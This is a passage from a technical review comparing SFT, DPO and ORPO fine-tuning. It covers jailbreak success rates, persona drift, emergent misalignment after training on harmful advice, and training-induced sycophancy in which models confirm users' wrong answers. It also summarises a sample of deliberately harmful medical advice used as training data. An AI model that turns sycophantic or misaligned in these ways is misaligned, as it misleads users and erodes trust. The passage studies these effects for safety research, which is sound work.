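| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

Outside GSM8K, the results don't distinguish between the methods. The largest difference is 1.6 points, and the intervals for each task all overlap. On GSM8K, ORPO's interval does not overlap with those for inoculation prompting, conditional fine-tuning and KL-regularised training. ORPO leads SFT by 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.6 points, so the lead is only just significant. With 60 possible comparisons in the table, a few should reach that level by chance.

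KL-regularised training's high rate on GSM8K contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that this method and ORPO substantially reduce both vulnerability and persona drift. Only ORPO has a lower average on GSM8K than SFT, which the abstract groups with the more vulnerable methods.

Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that averages over all training budgets hide a difference between the methods that appears late in training. They found that the methods differed little at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. With more training, attack success under the DAN jailbreak rose most steeply for SFT and DPO and was lowest for ORPO. Across the five models, results at 25,000 tokens depended mainly on the model. By 400,000 tokens they were beginning to group by training objective, and ORPO and inoculation prompting gave the best combinations of safety and accuracy.

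At the largest budget, 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, however, the two leading methods were almost equally safe. ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, while inoculation prompting had an attack success rate of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5%. The 0.6-point difference in attack success rate is smaller than either method's margin of error, even after averaging over all the budgets, whereas accuracy differs by 13.5 points. On these figures, inoculation prompting is the better choice of the two for someone who wants a model that is good at mathematics, unless persona drift is a serious concern.

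ORPO's 8.7% is also higher than its average of 6.8%, whereas inoculation prompting's 9.3% is lower than its average of 10.1%. If all four figures cover the same jailbreaks, the ORPO model was becoming more vulnerable by the end of training. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ORPO consistently stops vulnerability from growing.

LoRA may partly explain why the objectives do not differ clearly after small amounts of training. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduces the early collapse of refusals but protects less as training increases. If LoRA limited the damage under every objective, differences between objectives would appear only later. With full fine-tuning, they might appear after a few hundred examples.

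The training settings could also have affected the size of the differences. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor optimisation choices often cause the safety loss that people attribute to fine-tuning itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for all six objectives, which makes the comparison tidy, but one learning rate may not suit them all. Their batch size of two was also far smaller than the 16 to 64 at which Qi and colleagues saw extra damage.

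### Unsafe answers in the preference data

Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed across objectives, but the preference methods also trained on rejected answers, including unsafe ones, that SFT did not use. Some of ORPO's success in keeping its refusals could therefore come from this extra safety information rather than from a better loss function.

DPO used the same kind of data as ORPO, yet its attack success rate on GSM8K was 9.1%, slightly above SFT's, and its persona drifted. This suggests that if the unsafe answers helped ORPO, they did so only in combination with the SFT term or some other feature of its training. A useful control would be SFT on the same task answers with some example refusals mixed in, as Qi and colleagues did with Alpaca. If that model were as stable as the ORPO model, developers could get the same benefit without preference pairs.

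It is also unclear how strongly unsafe answers could have influenced training on mathematics. A chat model is very unlikely to give an unsafe answer to an arithmetic problem, so it already prefers the correct solution by a wide margin. For example, if both answers have 100 tokens, with an average probability per token of 0.6 for the correct solution and 0.1 for the unsafe answer, their log-probabilities differ by about 179.

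Under the DPO formula printed in the paper, which has no reference model, that difference would almost stop training from the start. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor that scales each update would start at about 0.00000002, compared with 0.5 under standard DPO. But the DPO models in the experiment became more accurate and their persona changed. This suggests that either the code did include a reference model or the rejected answers were much more plausible replies than in this example.

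ORPO's contrast between chosen and rejected answers must have been weak in either case. In the earlier one-token example, with a weight of 0.05, ORPO pushes the chosen answer up about 40 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. The contrast is even weaker when the model already strongly prefers the chosen answer. The loss function alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between ORPO and SFT.

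### Did ORPO drift less because it learned less?

ORPO also learned the mathematics more slowly. Its GSM8K accuracy was consistently below the other methods' between 25,000 and 100,000 tokens. At 800,000 tokens it was still far behind inoculation prompting, whose accuracy is close to SFT's. A model that has learned less of its training task may also have changed less in other ways.

Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO is slow because it has to optimise two terms at once. This explanation is not very convincing, because the contrastive term has so little weight. A simpler possibility is that the token budget counts both answers in each preference pair. ORPO would then have seen only about half as many correct solutions as SFT at the same budget, so its results at 800,000 tokens should be compared with SFT's at around 400,000, where SFT's drift was only beginning to show.

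Plotting persona drift (the change in P(match)) against learning (the gain in GSM8K accuracy) would test this. Each method would have its own curve, with one point per budget. If the ORPO points fell on the SFT curve, ORPO would have drifted less only because it had learned less, and a developer could get the same stability by stopping SFT earlier. If ORPO drifted less than SFT at equal accuracy, its objective would be protecting the persona. Vennemeyer and colleagues plot attack success against accuracy, but persona drift only against the number of tokens.

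*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) uses plots of this type to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B. With LoRA, the model generally forgot less of its earlier knowledge but also learned less. On mathematics instruction data, the two methods' curves were close, and full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off. On programming instructions, high-rank LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning and still led to less forgetting. Readers can thus use the plot to distinguish real protection from slow learning, although the answer may differ between datasets.

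Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much a model has learned, because training can change its style or confidence without changing its score. The horizontal axis could instead show the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), this predicts how much a model forgets under both SFT and reinforcement learning. In a small experiment with images of digits, forgetting plotted against KL divergence followed the same curve for both methods.

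The relationship is looser in practice. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities, so the divergence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that loss. Neither paper measured persona drift. It would therefore be best to draw the plot with both horizontal axes and trust a difference between ORPO and SFT only if it appears on both.

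### Protecting the model with separate data

A developer can also leave the task training as it is and add a second objective on a small amount of alignment data, meaning examples of the behaviour the model should keep. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways of doing this in *Selective Generalization*. They plotted each method's alignment against its task performance, so that a method could not look good just by learning less of the task. The seven included DPO and a KL penalty, but not ORPO.

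In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on a dataset of harmful medical advice. Training on this dataset is known to make models behave badly in other areas too. As an artificial test of control, the researchers wanted the model to learn the bad advice but behave well on everything else. They had roughly 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to help preserve its good behaviour.

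Mixing the alignment examples into the training data did not help, and slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight did help, but the model then learned the task less well. The best trade-offs came from a KL penalty calculated on the alignment examples, and from combining ordinary training on the task with DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Results varied little from run to run. A separate group working with the same medical data also found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing.

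A commenter on the post questioned the size of that gap, since a KL penalty on the alignment prompts is much like training on more of the model's own answers to them. The gap may arise because mixing can train the model to imitate text from another source, whereas the penalty keeps its answers close to those it gave before. That would fit the earlier finding that models lose less general ability when they train on their own refusals than on GPT-4o's.

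The second experiment is closer to training on a harmless task. Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic. It confirmed wrong answers that it could correct when asked directly, and it did so even on questions about medicine and capital cities.

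In the protective data, the model corrected a user about a capital city. The KL penalty was again promising, as was a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations of those examples. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that would affect performance on the protective data, gave the best result. But the margins of error were wide over six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

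DPO looks much better in these results than in the comparison by Vennemeyer and colleagues, probably because the two groups used it differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues used DPO to teach the task, whereas *Selective Generalization* used ordinary SFT for that and DPO only to preserve good behaviour. This combination is somewhat like ORPO, except that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses applies to separate prompts about the behaviour to be protected.

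The choice of prompts could also explain why KL-regularised training did so poorly on jailbreaks. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe a KL penalty on the task prompts, whereas Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep.

Even then, the protection was sometimes narrow. In the sycophancy experiment, only alignment data about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy task, in which a model learned to colour points by a rule that depended on an accompanying word. When they reversed the rule for words about positive emotions, the model's accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category restored accuracy mostly for that word alone. Adding examples with five words restored it more widely, but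 words for negative emotions remained difficult. Protective examples for a model that is learning mathematics would therefore need to cover many kinds of harmful request, including some written as mathematics problems.

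## Do other ways of measuring persona show the same differences?

The evidence that ORPO keeps a persona steadier than SFT or DPO comes from one Dark Triad questionnaire. A questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models' self-reports correlated only weakly with people's impressions of them. In some of that work, prompting a model to adopt a persona changed its self-reports more than its behaviour.

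Other measures don't confirm ORPO's advantage, largely because few researchers have used them to compare training methods. One experiment covers all three methods, but its scores are close to chance. Another uses SFT and DPO to train models on the same harmful data, and the ranking of the two methods depends on the test.

### Training a personality from essays

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a personality by training them on 2,467 personal essays written by people, averaging about 770 words each. Each essay is labelled positive or negative for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which makes 32 possible profiles.

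With SFT, the models learned to write an essay that fitted a given profile. With DPO and ORPO, the chosen essay fitted the profile and the rejected one came from a person with a different profile. In a second set of runs, the training prompts also included about half the items of a personality questionnaire, with answers that fitted the profile.

Rajput and colleagues then told each model which profile to adopt and gave it items from the IPIP-NEO, a standard Big Five questionnaire. They counted a success only when the answers matched the profile on all five traits. The table shows the number of successes out of 32. In cells with two figures, the first is for training on essays alone and the second is for training on essays and questionnaire items.

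| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Total out of 128 | 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 4 |

Random guessing would produce about four successes in 128. A model that ignored its instructions and gave the same answers for every profile would match exactly one profile in 32, which is also the most common result for DPO and ORPO. The differences in the totals are therefore too small to use for ranking the methods.

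The training settings would have made SFT hard to compare with the other two methods even if the scores had been higher. The paper's main text gives a LoRA rank of 8 for all three, but the defaults in the released code are different:

- **Size of the additions.** SFT used rank 8 and changed two of the seven weight matrices in each layer. DPO and ORPO used rank 16 and changed all seven. On Llama 3.1 8B, this gives about 3.4 million trainable numbers for SFT and 42 million for the preference methods.
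- **Precision.** SFT kept the frozen weights at 16 bits, while DPO and ORPO compressed them to 4 bits.
- **Amount of training.** SFT on essays alone used 1,652 examples, compared with 5,577 pairs for DPO and ORPO. The code also raises the learning rate gradually over the first 500 steps. The SFT run lasted only about 620 steps, so it reached the full rate near the end.

DPO and ORPO shared these settings, so they are easier to compare with each other. But Rajput and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and both methods scored about as well as guessing.

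### How much the score depends on the test

Models look much more accurate when each trait is scored separately. Rajput and colleagues note that earlier studies reported roughly 60% to 80% accuracy on single traits, where guessing would score 50%. If errors on the five traits were independent, a model with 60% accuracy on each would get the full profile right only 7.8% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy would do so 33% of the time. Rajput and colleagues' own models came close to the earlier single-trait results but failed on whole profiles.

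Scores also varied before any personality training. Rajput and colleagues repeated the experiment with "uncensored" versions of three models, which lack the usual safety restrictions. Before training, the uncensored Llama 3.1 8B matched one profile in one set of results and three in the other, presumably because the test items or prompts had changed. This two-profile difference is as large as any difference between methods in the main table.

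Rajput and colleagues do report one improvement from fine-tuning, less variation in questionnaire answers. They asked the questions in three formats, with numbers, phrases or letters as the possible answers, and variance fell by about 15% to 33%. They say this holds for preference training too, but their table of variances covers only SFT.

Lower variance doesn't necessarily mean a more stable persona. The variance is across the 32 profiles, so it partly reflects how much a model's answers change when it adopts different characters. A model that always chose the middle answer, whatever the profile, would have a variance of zero.

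### Measuring persona from activations

Researchers can avoid self-reports by measuring a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method called persona vectors, which starts from a plain-language description of a trait such as sycophancy. The model produces one set of answers that show the trait and another that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

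$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

The projection of a new activation onto this vector estimates how strongly the model is expressing the trait. Subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations suppresses the trait without retraining. A researcher could detect drift from fine-tuning by asking the model the same questions before and after training and comparing the average projections.

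Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this idea from single traits to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge model identified the answers that expressed the role well enough, and the researchers averaged the role-playing model's activations over those answers.

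The assistant axis is the average activation when the model answers as its usual self, minus the average for the roles it fully adopted. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its normal assistant character. A separate analysis of the main differences among the role vectors found a very similar direction in all three models, which suggests that the axis isn't just a product of how the researchers defined it.

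The axis also affects behaviour. Jailbreaks that assigned the model a harmful persona succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers.

But distance from the assistant doesn't directly measure danger. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, yet models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. A fine-tuned model could also become more manipulative while remaining recognisably an assistant, so its position on the axis might barely change. Persona vectors for the Dark Triad traits would therefore be a better check on the questionnaire results.

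None of the studies covered here uses persona vectors or the assistant axis to compare SFT, DPO and ORPO. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mostly studied finished chat models, whose training had already combined several methods. But they found that the axis has a similar meaning in base models, where pushing the models towards the assistant end produced more descriptions of helpful people such as therapists and consultants. This suggests that researchers could use one axis to follow a model through its stages of training.

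### Drift within a conversation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean a change in persona during a conversation, while the model's weights stay the same. Starting a new conversation removes this kind of drift. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the drift it causes can affect every conversation.

In a test of drift within conversations, other language models played the users for up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. A model's position thus seems to depend more on the current message than on gradual movement, although that message depends on the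 earlier conversation.

In another experiment, the model played a role in the first turn and received a harmful request in the second. It was more likely to give a harmful answer if its first answer was far from the assistant end. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues also limited drift directly, with a method they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

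Here $h$ is an activation, $v$ is the assistant axis and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted projection. For example, if $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds $2v$, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 5 or more, $h$ does not change. On the persona jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability.

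The training method could affect how much a model drifts during a conversation without affecting its answers to a questionnaire given at the start. Two fine-tuned models might begin at the same point on the axis, but one might leave its assistant character sooner when a distressed user confides in it. Comparing the models' positions at the first turn would measure drift caused by training, and comparing how far each had moved by the fifteenth turn would measure drift within the conversation.

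### Emergent misalignment with SFT and DPO

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour after training on a narrow kind of harmful data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after using SFT to train models to write insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored".

Emergent misalignment can occur without training a model to imitate bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice, as well as after SFT. Most research on the problem uses SFT, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) treats it as an effect of SFT.

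Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, compare SFT and DPO on the same data. They created 1,000 pairs of medical answers and 1,000 pairs of financial ones, each pairing a sound answer with a plausible but harmful one. In one medical example, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound answer says the child should see a doctor that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

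In each preference pair, the harmful answer was deliberately labelled as the chosen one. SFT trained the models only on the harmful answers, while DPO trained them on the pairs. Both used the same LoRA configuration.

The first test used 799 new pairs on eight subjects, including law, sport and relationships. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the harmful answer a higher average probability per token.

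| Model and training data | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, financial | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, financial | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, medical | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 |

On this test, DPO had the larger effect on Llama and SFT had the larger effect on Qwen. In the second test, the models answered eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, and a judge model scored the answers. The SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while none of the 800 answers from the DPO models were misaligned.

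The two tests therefore rank the methods differently on Llama. DPO made the model favour harmful answers when it compared two fixed texts, but did not make it write misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. The Brazilian-Portuguese model Manacá showed a similar mismatch between tests after safety DPO. The Dark Triad score also measures the probabilities of fixed answers, so it may be a poor guide to how a model's free writing has changed.

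Puri and Prakash also compared the models' activations for sound and harmful answers. On Llama, the angle between them was 19.0° before training. DPO widened it to between 51.0° and 56.4°, while SFT narrowed it to between 8° and 9°. On Qwen, DPO widened it from 18.9° to about 26°, and SFT changed it little. This is direct evidence that the two methods can alter a model's internal representations differently. But the angle measures how distinctly the model represents two kinds of answer, not the model's own character.

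The DPO models scored perfectly on the open-ended questions, but they could still be misaligned on prompts that resemble their medical or financial training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports this pattern in GPT-4o after training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model's misalignment almost vanished on the eight standard questions, but returned on two of them when the system prompt resembled the coding data.

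The size of the gap between SFT and DPO may also depend on the model and the run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training early could often prevent it. But *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment in all nine open models tested, with every dataset. Differences between the two papers' datasets may explain this disagreement. Puri and Prakash ran almost every configuration only once, so their result needs repeating with several seeds.

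Judges can also mistake a change in style for a change in character. *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a LessWrong post, describes a model trained on fiction that answered serious questions in a fictional style. The judge marked many of these answers as misaligned. The post's author argues that the fictional style is overfitting, and reserves the term emergent misalignment for a real shift in personality. Judges could be especially likely to make this mistake with SFT models, because SFT trains a model to imitate the style of its data.

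Puri and Prakash did not test ORPO. With a small $\lambda$, ORPO's loss is mostly SFT on the chosen answers, so it would probably cause more misaligned writing than DPO when those answers are harmful. That would reverse the order in the Dark Triad results. Both findings could be true, since the Dark Triad results concern harmless tasks rather than training on harmful advice.

### Using DPO to install a character

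Maiya and colleagues used DPO to change the character of three models on purpose. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B with 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. For each persona they wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers by following the constitution. The model being trained wrote the rejected answers in its ordinary voice. The training loss combined DPO with a weak SFT term and a KL penalty, so it included versions of all three ways to limit how much training changes a model.

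A second stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, used SFT on 12,000 transcripts that the model had generated after the DPO stage. In 10,000 of them the model described its own character, and the other 2,000 were conversations between two copies of the model.

One study measured the character of three models through their choices instead of a questionnaire. Before answering an ordinary request, the model received two trait words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and had to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. From 25,000 answers, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how often the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after they had all learned the loving persona. The same test would be useful for comparing SFT, DPO and ORPO.

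Maiya and colleagues tested whether the new characters lasted by telling the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. They used eight versions of this instruction with 500 prompts, and used a classifier to predict the intended persona from each answer. Characters that came only from a system prompt often broke down. Steering the activations worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuned characters were the most robust on average, and models trained in both stages did better than those trained only in the DPO stage.

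A second test started the fine-tuned model in a conversation that was already out of character. The original model gave the first answer in its usual helpful voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model had to continue. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
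| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO stage and introspective SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

These results show that SFT can deepen a character, at least when it follows DPO and uses the model's own writing. Maiya and colleagues did not train a model with SFT alone or with ORPO, so we can't conclude that DPO is better than either at installing a character. The second stage also added data and training, which may account for some of the improvement. Both robustness tests changed only the prompt or the preceding conversation, so it is unclear whether the characters would survive further fine-tuning on a task such as mathematics.

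## How do the weight changes made by the three methods differ?

Behavioural tests rank SFT, DPO and ORPO differently depending on the questions, the judge and the training data. Researchers can also compare the trained models directly by subtracting the starting weights from the final ones. In the published measurements, DPO changes the weights much less than SFT does, and in a largely unrelated direction. DPO usually runs at a lower learning rate, which explains part of both differences. There are few direct measurements of ORPO's weight changes.

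### Measuring a weight change

Imagine a model with only two weights, which multiplies its input by both of them. Both weights start at 1, and the task is to multiply the input by 4. Three training runs all succeed:

| Run | Final weights | Weight change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 4 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| B | 4 and 1 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| C | 2 and 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

**Size** is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes (for a whole matrix, the Frobenius norm). Run C learned the task as well as the others with less than half the change, so size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

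**Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two changes. It is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite changes. It is 0 for A and B, and 0.71 for A and C. In a space with a million dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.001. Unrelated changes should therefore have a cosine near zero, so a high cosine is strong evidence that two methods changed the weights in much the same way.

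**Linear mode connectivity** means that performance stays good all along the straight line between two models' weights. Halfway between A and B, both weights are 2.5, so the model multiplies by 6.25, which is wrong. There is a barrier between A and B because both models are good but their average is worse than either.

The other two measures apply to matrices. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix of changes into components, each with an input direction that it responds to, an output direction that it adds to, and a strength. **Principal angles** compare the sets of directions that two changes use. If each change uses only one direction, the principal angle is the angle between two lines, which is 90° for A and B. The changes (0, 3) and (0, −3) have a cosine of −1 but a principal angle of 0°, because they lie on the same line.

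**Effective rank** estimates how many components matter. One common definition is

$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is a component's share of the total strength. A two-by-two change with strengths of 3 and 3 has an effective rank of 2. With strengths of 3 and 0.1, the effective rank is only about 1.15.

### SFT and DPO on the same mathematics problems

The most detailed comparison comes from Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six methods on solutions that a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had written to a shared set of mathematics problems. A program marked each solution right or wrong. SFT imitated all the solutions, including the wrong ones, and DPO contrasted right with wrong. The other four methods are variations on imitation:

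- RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) imitates only the correct solutions.
- RIFT weights each solution by its reward.
- DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token.
- Offline GRPO weights each solution by how it scored relative to others for the same problem.

Every run used LoRA on the attention layers and started from the same random LoRA weights. The table compares each method's weight change with SFT's. The angles are medians over 144 weight matrices, measured between the ten strongest output directions of the two changes.

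| Method | Cosine with SFT | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.98 | 6.7° | 36° | about 16 |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 8.2° | 40° | about 16 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 18.5° | 76° | 14.8 |
| DFT | 0.57 | 26.7° | 85° | about 16 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 54.6° | 90° | 24.5 |

The effective rank of SFT's weight change was also about 16. Dropping or down-weighting the wrong solutions hardly altered the direction of the change, but DPO's change was nearly orthogonal to SFT's. It was also about 13 times smaller and spread over more components. Nikolich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B.

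DPO had the highest GSM8K accuracy of the six methods, but it only matched the untouched model. The untouched model scored 94.0%, while DPO scored 93.5% in one set of runs and 94.2% in another. DPO therefore mostly preserved an ability the model already had. Imitating the larger model's solutions with SFT lowered accuracy to 87.6%. The wrong solutions in SFT's data are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because RFT left them out and scored about the same.

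DPO's apparent lead on AIME26, a competition with only 30 questions, is less reliable. The DPO model answered nine correctly in one set of runs and four in the other, while the untouched model answered five.

Like DPO, online GRPO makes a small weight change in a different direction from SFT's. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model trains on its own newly generated answers. Its change was about a tenth the size of SFT's and had a cosine of only 0.025 with it, and the model still scored 93.7% on GSM8K.

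### How much is due to the training settings?

DPO's learning rate was a tenth of the rate for the other five offline methods, because higher rates made its training diverge. To test the effect of learning rate, Nikolich and colleagues trained SFT models at several rates. A tenfold increase made the weight change about three times larger and altered its direction, with a cosine of about 0.55 between the changes at the lower and higher rates. DPO's weight change was 13 times smaller, and its lower learning rate could account for roughly a factor of three of that. The lower rate could also account for some of the difference in direction, though probably not a cosine as low as 0.06.

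DPO also had less data, with about 1,800 pairs compared with about 75,000 solutions for the other methods. With batches of 32, the 1,000 training steps would have gone through DPO's pairs about 18 times and covered less than half of SFT's solutions.

The overall cosine can also be misleading when models train with LoRA. When Nikolich and colleagues ran SFT twice at DPO's learning rate with different random seeds, the two weight changes had a cosine of only 0.07, about as low as the cosine between SFT and DPO. This happens because LoRA's input-side weights start out random and largely determine which input directions the change responds to.

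The output side gives better evidence. The strongest output directions of the SFT changes had a similarity of 0.99 across the two seeds, but only 0.11 between SFT and DPO, which shared a seed. DPO's change therefore differs from SFT's in this experiment, although the separate effects of its loss, data and learning rate are unknown.

The evidence for a barrier between the methods is weaker. Nikolich and colleagues mixed the RIFT and DPO changes in different proportions and measured the loss on the correct final answer. They report a sharp barrier, but their values for the DPO half of the range, 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, rise steadily to the DPO model's own loss. A barrier usually means that some mixture does worse than both models. The test also requires the final answer immediately after the question, which puts a model that normally works through a long solution at a disadvantage. Nikolich and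 colleagues acknowledge that this affects the DPO model, whose correct AIME26 solutions had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT.

A comparison of internal activations is similarly ambiguous. In the later layers, the DPO model's activations were very different from those of the DFT and offline GRPO models. But DPO made a small change and kept the original accuracy, so the other methods may have changed those layers while DPO barely changed them. Comparing each model with the original model would show which had changed.

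DPO can produce weight changes of nearly the same size and rank whether or not the training data has anything useful to teach. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) includes a control that swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the training pairs. The resulting Qwen2.5-0.5B model ranked 51% of new pairs correctly, about the same as guessing, while two models trained with normal DPO ranked 65% and 74% correctly. All three weight changes had a size of 1.37, and their stable ranks were nearly equal. Stable rank puts more emphasis on the strongest component than effective rank does.

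SFT's change in the same paper had a size of 10.4, so DPO's was again much smaller. But SFT had the higher stable rank (0.097 against 0.053 on the paper's scale), whereas DPO had the higher effective rank in the mathematics experiment. Because the models, data and measures all differed, we can't safely conclude that DPO generally spreads its change over more components. *RL's Razor* reports that neither the size nor the sparsity of a weight change consistently predicted how much a model forgot.

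### ORPO and DPO at the same learning rate

The mathematics experiment did not include ORPO, but Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) compared it with DPO and KTO in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, using a single learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. They trained PLLuM-12B-instruct, a Polish chat model, on more than 20,000 human-labelled preference pairs that covered safety and ordinary topics. ORPO's contrast weight was 0.2.

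DPO and KTO changed the weights in the most similar directions, and ORPO's direction was less similar to DPO's. ORPO also changed the language modelling head far more than the other methods did. This final layer converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible token.

In Motyka and colleagues' setup, only ORPO was trained to predict the prompts as well as the answers, and they suggest that this extra learning signal caused the large change in the head. If they are right, part of ORPO's distinctive weight change comes from a choice in the TRL library, and a version of ORPO trained only on the answers might produce changes more like DPO's.

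ORPO's SFT term could also be responsible. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that SFT substantially changes the output head, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not. Training ORPO with and without the loss on the prompts would distinguish these explanations.

Motyka and colleagues then merged pairs of models to see whether the different changes were compatible. Linear merging averages the weights. For two orthogonal changes of equal size, such as (0, 3) and (3, 0), the average is (1.5, 1.5), which is 71% as large as either. Spherical merging preserves the size, giving (2.12, 2.12).

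A judge model compared the merged models' answers to 181 prompts with human-written answers. The table shows how far each equal merge scored above or below the average of its two source models, in percentage points over three runs. In each cell, the first figure is for linear merging and the second for spherical.

| Merged models | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Average of all seven criteria |
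|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO | −1.5 / +0.5 | −11.4 / +1.6 | −19.8 / +4.0 | −5.7 / +1.4 |
| ORPO and KTO | −0.6 / −0.5 | −1.7 / −3.1 | +6.8 / +12.6 | +0.1 / +1.6 |
| DPO and KTO | −0.4 / +0.2 | −6.3 / +8.5 | −22.2 / −11.7 | −4.8 / −0.8 |
| Two ORPO models | −0.2 / +0.2 | +0.9 / −3.5 | +4.3 / +8.0 | +1.1 / +0.8 |
| Two DPO models | 0.0 / −0.2 | +1.5 / +0.7 | −8.0 / −9.3 | −1.1 / −1.6 |
| Two KTO models | −0.4 / −0.2 | +0.1 / +1.4 | −1.3 / +1.8 | −0.6 / +0.7 |

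Safety scores barely changed in any merge, so ORPO and DPO evidently don't make incompatible changes to safety behaviour. Motyka and colleagues conclude that linearly merging models trained with different methods is no worse than merging models trained with the same method. That holds for safety, but not for conciseness or proactivity when one of the models was trained with DPO.

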